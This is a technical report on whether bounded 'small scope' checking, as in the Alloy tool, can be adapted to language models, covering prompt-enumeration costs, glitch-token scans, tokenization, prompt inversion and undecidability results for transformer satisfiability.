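# What "small instance" could mean for neural networks, language models and agents

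## What a scope is in software checking, and what counts as an input to a language model

Bounded checking tests a software design on every case up to a chosen size. A tool takes a description of the design, a property the design should have and a size limit, then searches all the cases within that limit for one that breaks the property. The method relies on the experience that most design flaws show up in small cases.

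Whether the idea of a small scope carries over to neural networks depends on what "small" means there. A software design has countable objects, such as users, files or messages, whereas a neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights, and its inputs are images, text or whole conversations. One could limit the length of a prompt, how far a picture may differ from an original, or how many actions a system takes before somebody looks at the result. Each limit gives a different set of cases, and some sets are far easier to check than others.

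In this report, an instance is one complete case, such as a single prompt or a single arrangement of files and folders. A counterexample is an instance on which the system violates the property being checked.

### How Alloy searches for a counterexample

This report's approach is modelled on Alloy, a language and tool for software design that Daniel Jackson's group developed at MIT. *Alloy* (Jackson, 2019) demonstrates the tool on a simplified version of a real web browser problem, cross-site request forgery. In this attack, a malicious page makes the user's browser send a hidden request to a site where the user is already logged in, and the browser attaches the login credentials automatically. One proposed defence has the browser label every request with its origin. A server can then refuse any request whose label names neither the user's browser nor the server itself.

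The Alloy description of this defence has two basic kinds of object: endpoints (clients and servers) and HTTP events (requests and responses). Relations between them record, for instance, where an event comes from, where it goes, and which further requests a response contains. Logical constraints define how the browser computes the label. A request embedded in a response inherits that response's origin, and a redirect (a response that sends the browser to another address) inherits the origin of the request it answers. The property to be checked is that a bad server can never cause a request to reach a good server that enforces the labels, provided the user sends nothing directly to the bad server.

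The command to check this property ends with "for 5", which limits the search to at most five endpoints and five events. This limit is called the scope. Alloy found a counterexample in 30 milliseconds on a 2012 laptop. In the counterexample, the client sends a request to the good server, whose response contains a request to the bad server. The bad server answers with a redirect, which triggers a new request to the good server. Under the rules above, that last request carries the good server's own label, so the good server accepts it even though the bad server caused it.

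The shortest attack in this model takes five events. The bad server can act only by answering a request, that request must be embedded in another response, and that response must answer an earlier request. The same check with a limit of four events would have found no attack, and the design would have looked sound.

*Syntax for check statements*, a page of Alloy's documentation, calls the tool's search "complete up to scope", meaning that Alloy will find any counterexample within the scope. If it finds none, larger counterexamples may still exist, so Jackson (2002), in *Micromodels of Software*, describes the tool as a refuter, not a prover.

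A scope can set a separate limit for each kind of object. Practical Alloy's *Commands in detail*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example "for 3 Object, 2 Name, 2 Entry" for a model of a file system. Such scopes cannot always be ranked by size, since a check with up to three objects and two names covers cases that a check with up to two objects and four names does not, and vice versa. A scope can also cover less than its limits suggest. In the same file system, a limit of three objects never produces a case with three files, because the root directory counts as one of the three objects.

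### The small-scope hypothesis

Jackson trusts such searches because of the small-scope hypothesis, which the 2019 article states as "most bugs can be demonstrated with small counterexamples". An earlier set of slides, Jackson, Shlyakhter and Sridharan (2003), in *alloy*, gives a more modest version, that many bugs have small counterexamples and models often have many bugs. The number of bugs matters because a designer who starts with a dozen flaws can learn that something is wrong even if only some of them show up in a small instance.

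The hypothesis is an observation about the designs people write, not a theorem, and no theorem of that generality is available. Alloy's logic is undecidable, which means no algorithm can determine, for every design and property, whether the property holds. If a rule could compute from any design a size large enough to expose every flaw, searching up to that size would be such an algorithm.

The evidence comes from case studies, many of which, according to Jackson, repeated an analysis at several scopes and showed afterwards that a small one would have caught every bug discovered. In the study behind the browser example, researchers at Berkeley and Stanford examined five web security mechanisms, confirmed two known vulnerabilities and found three new ones, all within a scope of 8 and two minutes of computing. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, reports the same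 pattern for the specifications of two languages for programming graphics chips. All the problems appeared on small examples. After the repairs, the team searched well past the size at which the last problem had appeared and found no more.

This record is biased in favor of the hypothesis, because none of these studies would have found a flaw that needs forty objects. Donaldson partly addresses this by continuing to search after the last discovery, but adds that larger counterexamples remain possible. Some flaws cannot appear in small scopes at all. For example, if a program mishandles a thousand-entry buffer only when it is full, no test with fewer entries will reveal the flaw.

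For the length of a run, as opposed to the number of objects, a designer can sometimes prove that a limit is sufficient instead of relying on experience. The 2003 slides describe asking Alloy for a run of a given length in which no state occurs twice. If no such run exists, every reachable state appears in some shorter run, so checking longer runs can't uncover any more bad states. The proof holds only for the chosen number of objects.

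### Why a huge number of instances need not defeat a check

A small scope can still contain many instances. With five objects and one relation between pairs of them, such as "links to", there are 5 × 5 = 25 ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself. Each pair either belongs to the relation or does not, so the relation has 2^25 possible values, about 34 million. A computer that tries a billion cases a second can check them all in about a thirtieth of a second.

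But a design has more than one relation, and the numbers multiply. With five relations there are 2^125 combinations, about 4 × 10^37, and the same computer would need roughly a hundred billion times the age of the universe to check them. With ten relations, the case that Jackson and colleagues use, there are 2^250, or about 10^75. The tool therefore can't rely on enumeration, which means checking the instances one by one.

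Alloy uses a symbolic check, which covers very many instances together without running each one. It assigns one true-or-false variable to each possible pair, 250 of them for the ten relations, and translates the design and the negation of the property into one logical formula over these variables. Any assignment that makes the formula true is a counterexample. Finding such an assignment, or showing that none exists, is the satisfiability problem (SAT), and computer scientists have spent decades building fast solvers for it. A solver fixes a few variables and works out the consequences. If three values already contradict the design, it discards every assignment that contains those three, which rules out 2^247 instances.

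Alloy also removes duplicates. The five objects in an instance are interchangeable, so if two instances differ only in which object has which name, checking one is enough. Five objects can exchange names in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. If values that differ only by such a renaming are counted once, the 34 million values of a single relation shrink to 291,968. Alloy adds constraints to the formula that let the solver skip many of these duplicates, a technique called symmetry breaking. This helps, but it is not the main thing that makes the check feasible. If all ten relations hold among the same five objects, dividing by 120 still leaves more than 10^73 instances.

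A count of 10^75 instances rules out checking them one by one, but a solver may still be able to cover them all if the problem's structure lets it rule out many instances at once. The count doesn't show whether the problem has such a structure. SAT is intractable in the worst case, and solvers succeed because the formulas that come up in practice are seldom the worst. Solvers can still slow down sharply as the scope grows. In *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design*, Cunha (2026) measured how long Alloy took to verify twelve small designs. For one of them, a course enrolment system linked to a forum, the time rose from 3.5 seconds with two objects of each kind to 35 seconds with three and 745 seconds with four. The version of Alloy that Cunha used also limits the number of steps in a run. Raising that limit from eight to twelve, with three objects of each kind, increased the time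 for the same design from 6 seconds to 233.

Alloy is poorly suited to checking neural networks, which consist almost entirely of multiplication and addition. The tool treats numbers as strings of bits, and Jackson calls it unsuitable for heavily numeric applications. Any symbolic check of a network needs other tools, such as arithmetic solvers or methods that compute upper and lower bounds on the output for a whole region of inputs.

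### Size measures, and four questions to ask of each

To use scopes outside software checking, we need a substitute for the number of objects. A size measure assigns each instance x a number s(x), and a check within scope n covers every x with s(x) ≤ n. A larger scope therefore includes the smaller ones. If the measure assigns a list of numbers, the scope is a list of limits, and an instance is within scope only if each of its numbers is at or below the corresponding limit.

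The definition asks for very little. The number need not be whole: the distance between an altered image and the original is a size measure as well. Nor does the definition promise that the instances within a scope are few, or that failures gather at the small end. Those are separate facts about each measure, and four questions bring them out:

- What is bounded?
- How many instances remain within the bound?
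- How does the check cover them? It may enumerate them or reason about them symbolically. It may also draw a random sample, which supports at most a statistical statement about the rest.
- What lies outside the bound?

In the browser example, the bound is five endpoints and five events. The model has six relations of up to 25 pairs each, so there are about 2^150 combinations, or 10^45, before the constraints rule some out. A SAT solver covers them symbolically. The check does not cover attacks with six or more events or anything the description omits, including mistakes a programmer makes when implementing the design.

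### What a language model takes in and gives out

With a language model, the difficulty begins before any measuring, because several different things could serve as the instance.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the set of all tokens it can use. V stands for both the vocabulary and its size, which ranges from tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand in current models. The prompt is the text the model receives, and the context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once, often hundreds of thousands. Because the vocabulary size and the context window are both finite, the set of all prompts is finite too, though there are V^n prompts of n tokens.

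Alloy saves work by treating names as interchangeable, but this saving is not available for language models because tokens are far from interchangeable. Swapping "now" and "not" throughout a prompt produces a different request, and the model will respond differently. Donaldson notes that the benefit of exploiting symmetry shrinks as a system becomes less symmetric and vanishes where there is no symmetry.

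A forward pass is one run of the network on a given text. It gives each of the V tokens a probability of coming next. Donaldson describes this as a well-defined mathematical function of the weights and the preceding tokens, so anyone who wants to check it has a definite object to prove things about. The software that serves a model to users takes many shortcuts to compute this function quickly, and whether it computes the function faithfully is a separate question.

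A reply takes many forward passes. After each one, the software samples a token, meaning it picks one at random according to the probabilities, and appends it to the text. It then runs the network again, and continues until a special token marks the end or the reply reaches a length limit. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours more likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely one.

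With sampling, the same prompt can produce different replies. Cunha gave GPT-5.5, at temperature 1, the same design task three times for each of three applications. The three runs produced three different designs for two of the applications and two different designs for the third. Anyone stating a property of a language model therefore has to specify which replies it covers. If it covers only the reply at temperature zero, the prompt alone determines the outcome and can serve as the instance. If it covers every reply the model could give, an instance is a prompt together with a reply. The property may instead limit the total probability of bad replies to a prompt, and no single reply can confirm that the limit holds.

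In a conversation, a turn is one user message together with the model's reply. The model keeps no separate record of earlier turns, so the software puts the whole conversation so far in the context window each time, and the network receives a ten-turn conversation as one long prompt. The difference matters to a checker because the user wrote only part of that prompt and the model wrote the rest. Limiting the user's words does not determine what the model will have written by the tenth turn. Each turn also makes the text longer, so the conversation never returns to an earlier state, and looking for runs without repetition does not help to find a sufficient number of turns to check.

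An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, which are programs such as a search engine, a calendar or a code compiler. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the context window. The full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results is the agent's trajectory.

Cunha's experiment gives a short example of a trajectory, with Alloy as the tool. The language model had to write rules that keep the course enrolment system consistent, meaning that every enrolled student has a guest account in the forum and every forum with members has an administrator. In one of the three runs on this task, the model received a description of the system and proposed a set of rules. Alloy returned a counterexample, a sequence of actions that left the system inconsistent. The model revised its rules. Alloy checked again,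 with up to three objects of each kind and ten steps, and found nothing wrong, so the run ended. A second model translated each proposal into Alloy's language, and a fixed program then ran Alloy, whereas many agents choose for themselves which tool to call and when.

Even this small run has several sizes: the number of tokens in each message, the number of proposals (two here; Cunha allowed at most ten), the number of tool calls, and the number of models at work. A scope for an agent may therefore be a list of numbers, as it is in Alloy. But an agent's limits are less independent than Alloy's, where a limit on names usually doesn't affect the number of files. Every turn and tool result uses tokens, so a limit on the total length of the text also limits how many turns and results can occur.

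Tool results also come from outside the model. In Cunha's loop they follow from the proposed rules, because Alloy is a program with a definite task. But an agent that reads web pages or incoming mail can receive any text. For such an agent, limiting the number of tool calls does not bound how many trajectories remain unless there is also a limit on what each call can return.

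## Token length: counting every prompt of one, two and three tokens

The most obvious way to measure the size of a language model's input is the length of the prompt in tokens. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a check within scope n has to cover V + V^2 + ... + V^n prompts. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, defines a model's set of prompts by the same sum, with the context window as n. Nearly all of these prompts have the full n tokens, so the sum is barely larger than V^n. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, for example, there are 200,000 three-token prompts for every two-token prompt.

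Developers publish the vocabulary sizes of open models, the ones whose weights anyone can download. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, list 262,144 tokens for Google's Gemma 4, 248,320 for Qwen3.8 and 154,880 for GLM-4.7. A round 200,000 gives these estimates:

| Prompt length | Number of prompts | Time at a million prompts a second | Operations, for 100 billion active parameters |
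|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 2 × 10^5 | 0.2 seconds | 4 × 10^16 |
| 2 tokens | 4 × 10^10 | 11 hours | 8 × 10^21 |
| 3 tokens | 8 × 10^15 | 250 years | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 4 tokens | 1.6 × 10^21 | 50 million years | 3.2 × 10^32 |
| 20 tokens | 10^106 | 3 × 10^92 years | 2 × 10^117 |

A smaller vocabulary means fewer prompts, but it also cuts text into shorter pieces, so three tokens usually hold less text. Mistral-7B, an older model, has 32,000 tokens and therefore 3.3 × 10^13 three-token prompts, which would take about a year to run at the same speed. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) ran toy transformers (the type of network behind language models) on every input. This was feasible because the vocabulary had 64 tokens and the inputs had four positions, which gives about 17 million inputs.

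### The cost in computation

The last column of the table uses the rule of thumb that a forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for each new token, because the network uses each parameter, or weight, in about one multiplication and one addition. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count. For example, the larger of the two open models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active.

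The column also assumes that the software reuses earlier computation. If 200,000 prompts share their first two tokens, the software can process them once and store the result. It then processes only one new token for each prompt, and the three-token prompts take 2 × 10^11 × 8 × 10^15 = 1.6 × 10^27 operations.

Companies train their largest models at about this scale. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Other frontier models apparently needed less. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's record of how well its models predict text. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the same post states that the company's frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations. A reply there notes that, given the word "mostly",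 the largest ones could have used more. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, guessed about 10^27 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

So running a model with 100 billion active parameters on every three-token prompt would take roughly three times as much computation as the largest known training run. A model like gpt-oss, with 5.1 billion active parameters, would need 8 × 10^25 operations, about a sixth of that run. The table's figure of 250 years assumes a million prompts a second. At that rate, the larger model would fully occupy 200 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would finish in about half a year.

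A large company could therefore check every three-token prompt, using about as much computation as it takes to train a frontier model. Checking every four-token prompt would take 200,000 times as much. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth somehow continued, the prompt length that could be checked in full would increase by one token every seven or eight years, provided the models being checked didn't grow as well.

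All these figures assume one forward pass per prompt. If the property concerns whole replies, and the model answers each prompt with a hundred tokens at temperature zero, the compute required rises about a hundredfold.

### What scans of a whole vocabulary have found

Enumerating every one-token prompt takes little compute, and researchers have done it to look for glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that make a model behave strangely when they appear in its input. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

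Such tokens arise because developers usually build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, separately from the model, using a smaller collection of text. A string that is common in the tokenizer's data gets its own token even if it hardly ever appears in the model's training data. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) called these tokens under-trained and looked for them in a wide range of open models.

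Land and Bartolo normally tested only some of the tokens, which they chose by examining embeddings, the lists of learned numbers that represent tokens inside the network. The embeddings of neglected tokens look different. In many models, training gradually shrinks the input embedding of a token that never occurs. In models that use the same embeddings for reading and writing, Land and Bartolo measured how closely each embedding pointed in the same direction as those of tokens known to be unused. They set aside tokens that they could not test through ordinary text, ranked the rest by these measures, and tested the most suspicious 2 percent. The test prompts repeated a token in a way that would make any normal token a very likely continuation. If the model still gave the token a probability below 1 percent on every prompt, they counted it as confirmed neglected.

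The test typically confirmed 5 to 50 percent of the candidates, or 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary. For one model, OLMo, testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 bad ones. The shortcut had tested 993 tokens and confirmed 175. It found 92 percent of the bad tokens with 2 percent of the tests, but only the full enumeration could show that it had missed 16.

A scan has to be repeated for every model, even when models share a tokenizer. GPT-2, GPT-J and Phi-2 all use the GPT-2 tokenizer, yet Land and Bartolo confirmed "SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. They suspect that the training data for GPT-J and Phi-2 differed more than GPT-2's did from the text used to build the tokenizer.

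Much of the later work also tries to avoid running every token. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), Li and colleagues examined 182,517 tokens across seven models and built a detector that looks for dense clusters of embeddings. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes GlitchProber, which trains a simple classifier on the network's internal activity for a small sample of tokens and uses it to screen the rest, and GlitchMiner, which searches for the tokens after which the model's next-token prediction is most uncertain. Developers can also use such methods to improve a tokenizer. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two versions of a small model trained with different tokenizers, using a method based on Land and Bartolo's. The version whose tokenizer reserved the last tenth of its vocabulary for multi-word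 phrases had far fewer suspicious tokens.

Tang and colleagues went back to testing every token in the vocabulary. They gave ten models three tasks for each token: repeat the string, spell it character by character, and count its characters. The models answered at temperature zero, with a limit of 64 tokens. Tang and colleagues counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. The share of glitch tokens ranged from 11.86 percent for Qwen3.8-27B to 19.50 percent for Mistral-7B, and averaged 14.88 percent.

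That is far above Land and Bartolo's 0.1 to 1 percent. The looser definition probably explains much of the gap, since miscounting the letters of a string is a much milder fault than being almost unable to produce it. The counting task accounts for only part of the gap, though, because tokens that failed no other task made up between 15 and 29 percent of each model's glitch tokens.

The faults also occur in more practical tasks. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and asked the models to answer a question about the string, copy it exactly and complete a code identifier containing it. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7 percent of the tokens.

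These scans put each token inside a fixed instruction such as "Repeat the string", so they cover every way of filling one blank, not every one-token prompt. For Gemma 4, 262,144 tokens times three instructions gives 786,432 prompts. Only the number of free tokens is small. The prompt around them can be any length, but the result holds only for the chosen instructions.

Finding no failures in a scan with one blank also doesn't show that a scan with two blanks would find none. Tang and colleagues tried to repair glitch tokens by replacing each with several normal tokens that spell the same text. Every replacement token had passed all three tasks alone, but some combinations worked much better than others. When the researchers ignored how neighbouring tokens performed together, the share of glitch tokens they could repair in Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.5 to 81.7 percent. They measured only the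 pairs they needed for possible repairs, since this vocabulary has 6 × 10^10 pairs. By the estimates above, a large company could afford to run a model on all of them, but it would still need an automatic test that can distinguish a bad response to two arbitrary tokens from one that merely expresses confusion.

### Checking only natural text

Most of the 10^106 twenty-token prompts are gibberish, so one could try to check only those that a person might write. Information theory gives a rough count of these. Suppose each token of ordinary text carries H bits of information on average, given the tokens before it. A typical text of n tokens then has a probability of about 2^(-nH), and since the probabilities sum to at most one, there are about 2^(nH) such texts. A token picked at random from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries 17.6 bits, but a token of ordinary text carries far less on average because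 much of the text is predictable.

The value of H depends on the kind of text and the tokenizer. Developers estimate it whenever they measure pretraining loss, which Kaplan describes as a measure of how well a model compresses text. A model that predicts imperfectly overestimates H, so the estimate falls as models improve. The figures here assume 3 bits per token, and a modest change in that assumption matters a great deal:

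- At 2 bits, there are 2^40 twenty-token texts, about 10^12. A million prompts a second would cover them in thirteen days.
- At 3 bits, there are 2^60, about 10^18, which would take 37,000 years.
- At 4 bits, there are 2^80, about 10^24, and the time rises to 38 billion years.

The true number for twenty tokens is probably higher than an estimate using an H measured on long documents, because the opening words of a text are harder to predict with so little before them. The formula is also accurate only for long texts. Short texts vary widely in probability, so covering nearly all of what people write would mean including many of the less likely ones.

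Even so, the reduction in computation is large. At 3 bits per token, the computation needed to cover all three-token prompts would cover natural texts of about eighteen tokens, the length of a short sentence. The number of texts still grows exponentially, by a factor of eight with each added token.

The larger problem with this restriction is that a check of typical texts would miss most of the faults that the vocabulary scans found, because under-trained tokens are rare in text almost by definition. Yet such strings do reach models. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", a single glitch token that resembles the name of an icon library. When asked about it, the model described a game about building forts, but with a space between "fort" and "awesome" it described the icon library. An attacker can also choose a prompt because it is unusual. Checking natural text can therefore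 support a claim about ordinary use, but not about every prompt within the scope.

### Merging prompts that a model treats alike

To save work the way Alloy does with symmetry breaking, a language model checker would need to group prompts so that it has to run only one from each group. Different encodings of the same text seem like the natural candidates for such a group.

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. They start from single bytes and repeatedly merge neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of rules, which gives each text one standard encoding. Other token sequences can spell the same text, for instance by using two short tokens in place of one long one. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) counts 78 encodings of "Hello, world" in GPT-2's vocabulary, and the number grows exponentially with the length of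 the text.

If users can send only text, the tokenizer always supplies the standard encoding, so a check can leave out all other sequences. Many three-token prompts still remain. Tokenizers commonly split text before each space, so a sequence of whole-word tokens, each with its leading space, is normally a standard encoding. If only a quarter of a 200,000-token vocabulary consisted of such words, they would form 50,000^3, or 1.25 × 10^14, three-token prompts. Checking them at a million a second would take about four years. But anyone who runs an open model can bypass the tokenizer and feed in any sequence of tokens, so a check for that case can't leave out the other sequences.

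If a system accepts arbitrary token sequences, testing one encoding of a text doesn't show how the system handles the others. In Vieira and colleagues' example, GPT-2 receives "In the kingdom of the blind, the" and continues with "one-eyed man is king", giving the token for "one" with its leading space a probability of 0.98. If the user types that space at the end of the prompt, the tokenizer splits the text differently, the probability of "one" drops to 5 in 10 million, and GPT-2 continues with "ills of the world". Across ten models, Tang and colleagues fixed an average of 85 percent of glitch tokens by changing only the encoding and keeping the text the same.

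*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) argues that two different prompts almost never lead to exactly the same state inside the network, which would make everything after that point identical. The paper considers the network's final internal state at the last token of the prompt, a list of numbers from which the network computes the probabilities of the next token. It proves that the function from prompts to these states is injective with probability one, meaning that it never gives two different prompts the same state.

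The proof takes two different prompts and treats the distance between their states as a function of the weights. Because the network consists of smooth operations, this function is zero either for all possible weights or only on a set of weights with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have zero probability of falling in the set where the distance is zero. The context window allows only finitely many pairs of prompts, and finitely many sets without volume still have no volume together. Finally, the researchers show that steps of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, do not map a region with volume to a set without volume.

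They also looked for collisions, meaning pairs of different prompts with the same state. They compared about 5 billion pairs among 100,000 prompts taken from web text, encyclopedia articles and code, and found none. They then took the ten prompts whose states lay closest together, appended every token of the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. This gave, by their count, more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions. Both tests covered far fewer prompts than pairs. For Gemma 3, the second test used only about 2.6 million prompts.

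The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. Von Strauss found no collisions in full precision or when rounding the network's internal values to 8 bits, but found a modest number at 4 bits. On a real computer, collisions are unavoidable for very long prompts. A state of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible values, and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens yields more prompts than that once prompts reach about 3,700 tokens. None of this helps a checker with short prompts, which could save work only by knowing about a collision before running both prompts.

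Injectivity still allows different prompts to produce the same behaviour. At temperature zero, the 4 × 10^10 two-token prompts lead to at most 200,000 next tokens, so very many prompts must share one. A checker could merge prompts that share a next token if the property concerns only that token, but it would need a symbolic check to prove that a whole group leads to the same token without running each prompt.

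Nikolaou and colleagues also describe a search that succeeds despite the V^n count. Their algorithm, SipIt, reconstructs an unknown prompt from the model's internal states at all of the prompt's positions. Because the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, SipIt can try candidates for the first token until the state matches, keep that token, and go on to the second. For a twenty-token prompt in GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this takes at most about a million trials, although there are 10^94 possible prompts. In a test on 100 prompts, SipIt recovered every token, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. The search is fast because SipIt can recognise each correct token as soon as it tries it. Someone looking for a prompt that makes a model misbehave generally has no such signal, since the first nineteen tokens of a harmful prompt may look no different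 from those of a harmless one.

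## The shortest input that triggers a behaviour: theoretical results for transformers

A large company could run a model on every three-token prompt but not on every four-token prompt, so exhaustive testing covers only very short prompts. This would matter less if every transformer with an unsafe input also had a short unsafe input. In Alloy, a designer can sometimes prove a similar limit on how long a run needs to be checked. Theorists have looked for such limits for transformers, mostly in simplified networks that read a text and either accept or reject it.

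### Unsafe inputs as a satisfiability problem

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether a given transformer encoder accepts any input. An encoder reads a whole text and returns a result, here a single number, instead of writing a continuation. It accepts the text if the number is 1. Alloy's solvers handle a similar problem, but they search for values that make a formula true rather than a text that a network accepts.

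Many safety questions take this form. In an example from Sälzer and colleagues, an encoder should accept a message only if a permitted value directly follows every key, as a number might follow the word "port" in a settings file. An unsafe input is a message that the encoder accepts even though some key lacks its value. To find out whether one exists, we can add a component that detects keys without values, and let the combined network accept a message only if the encoder accepts it and the component detects such a key. Any message the combined network accepts is a counterexample, and if it accepts none, the encoder has the desired property.

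The same approach works for a language model's next token. Let a network accept a prompt exactly when the model's most likely next token is a specific forbidden token. The satisfiability problem is then to decide whether any prompt makes that token the most likely.

### Why no algorithm works for every transformer

Sälzer and colleagues proved that satisfiability is undecidable for one idealised class of encoders. These encoders receive the exact position of every token, however long the text. Their attention heads, the parts that gather information from other positions, use hardmax, which averages over the positions with the highest score and ignores the rest. Real transformers use softmax, which gives every position some weight and gives more to those with higher scores.

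The proof relies on a tile puzzle with rules for which tiles may lie side by side and which may lie above one another. The player has to fill a triangle with one tile in its first row, two in its second, and so on for any number of rows, starting with one given tile and ending with another. No algorithm can determine for every set of tiles whether a solution exists, because the rules can encode the steps of any computer program.

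A text can list the tiles row by row, one token per tile. The researchers constructed a four-layer encoder that accepts the text exactly when it describes a solution. The first two layers compute each tile's row and column from its position. In the third layer, attention heads fetch the neighbouring tiles and check the rules. For a tile in the fifth row, for example, the tile in the same column of the next row comes five tokens later. The last layer combines the results of these checks. An algorithm that could decide satisfiability for these encoders would also solve the tile puzzle, which no algorithm can do.

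So no general rule can give a sufficient test length for this class. As in Alloy, such a rule would let us decide satisfiability by trying every text up to that length. As the encoders in this class grow, the length of their shortest accepted texts must therefore outgrow every function a computer can calculate.

The result holds under several changes to the idealised network. Sälzer and colleagues showed that it remains true when the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. They left the softmax case open, but *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves undecidability for softmax transformers with two attention layers, even if the network has no information about the order of the tokens. Such a network can still test whether the counts of different tokens satisfy a polynomial equation, and no algorithm can tell for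 every such equation whether it has a whole-number solution. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equations to show that no computable limit exists for two-layer transformers that do not round numbers inside the attention heads.

### Limiting the length

If we allow only texts of up to n tokens, the problem becomes decidable, because an algorithm can try them all, but it can still be very hard. Complexity theory measures difficulty by how the required time or memory grows with the length of the problem's description. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can verify a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. For NEXPTIME, verification time may grow exponentially. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as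 hard as every other problem in it. SAT, for example, is NP-complete.

A description of the bounded problem contains the encoder and the number n. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved that, for any class that includes their idealised encoders, the problem is NP-complete if we write n in unary, as a row of n strokes, and NEXPTIME-complete if we write it in binary.

Writing n in binary instead of unary can make the problem harder because the same work is measured against a shorter description. In both cases, a solution is a text of up to n tokens, and verifying it means running the encoder on that text, which takes time polynomial in n. Suppose n is one million. In unary, the description contains a million strokes, so a million-token text is about as long as the description. In binary, n has only 20 digits, so the text is far longer than the number that sets its limit, and each extra digit doubles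 that limit.

A context window is a limit of this kind, so the problem is decidable for any deployed model. But the number of possible prompts is still enormous. With a vocabulary of 200,000 and a window of 200,000 tokens, it has about a million digits. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a checker with access only to a model's outputs needs on the order of V^n queries in the worst case, where V is the vocabulary size and n is the prompt length, because any untested prompt could be the only bad one.

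A checker with access to the weights may do better. Unary notation suits a context window, because anyone who runs the model on a prompt has to store the whole prompt anyway. In that notation, the problem is no harder in principle than SAT, which Alloy's solvers often handle well. But the formulas that describe a large transformer may lack the structure those solvers rely on.

### Limiting the precision

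Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange showed that this makes satisfiability decidable even if texts can have any length. Because the network has limited precision, it can't distinguish all long texts from one another, so a long enough text contains a stretch that we can cut out without changing the result. The proof assumes that the positional information repeats after a fixed number of tokens. The length of the stretch is a multiple of that number, so the remaining tokens keep their positional information.

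By repeating such cuts, we can shorten any accepted text to at most 2^(p(s)) tokens, where s measures the network's size and p is a fixed polynomial. This puts satisfiability in NEXPTIME. If the positional information can take any form, the problem remains decidable, but it is at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME.

A sufficient test length therefore exists here, but it is too long to use in practice. The measure s includes the vocabulary, and for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, 2^200,000 alone has more than 60,000 digits. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives an explicit formula for a sufficient length C for fixed-precision transformers without positional information. If two such transformers agree on every text up to length C, they agree on all texts. If one of them never accepts anything, C is an upper limit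 on the length of the shortest text that the other accepts.

The proof treats the comparison of the two networks as a machine that reads the text from left to right and records which patterns have occurred. Patterns are never removed from the record, so it can change only a limited number of times. We can drop every token that leaves the record unchanged, and the shortened text still leads to the same disagreement.

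C is the smaller of two expressions. One grows exponentially with the number of values in an attention head's vectors, and the other depends on the number of layers and the vocabulary. For two networks with 50 layers, 128 values per head, 8-bit numbers and 200,000 tokens, both expressions exceed 10^300. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not yet give realistic numbers for particular models.

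A better proof could reduce these figures, but some networks would still need a long input. Yang and colleagues describe a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision that accepts exactly the texts containing the token "a" at least 2^p times. The shortest text it accepts has 65,536 tokens with 16 bits of precision and more than four billion with 32 bits.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies programs in a simple language that can express the same behaviours as fixed-precision transformers. It proves that if such a program accepts at least one text, it accepts one that has a description of length polynomial in the size of the program. The description may replace a repeated block with the block and the number of repetitions, so the text itself can be much longer.

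A checker could therefore measure size by the length of the description, and a small scope would then include some extremely long texts. But the number of descriptions still grows exponentially with their length. Yang and colleagues' translation can also turn a transformer into an exponentially larger program, and they leave open whether there is a translation with only polynomial growth.

### A small network with an enormous shortest input

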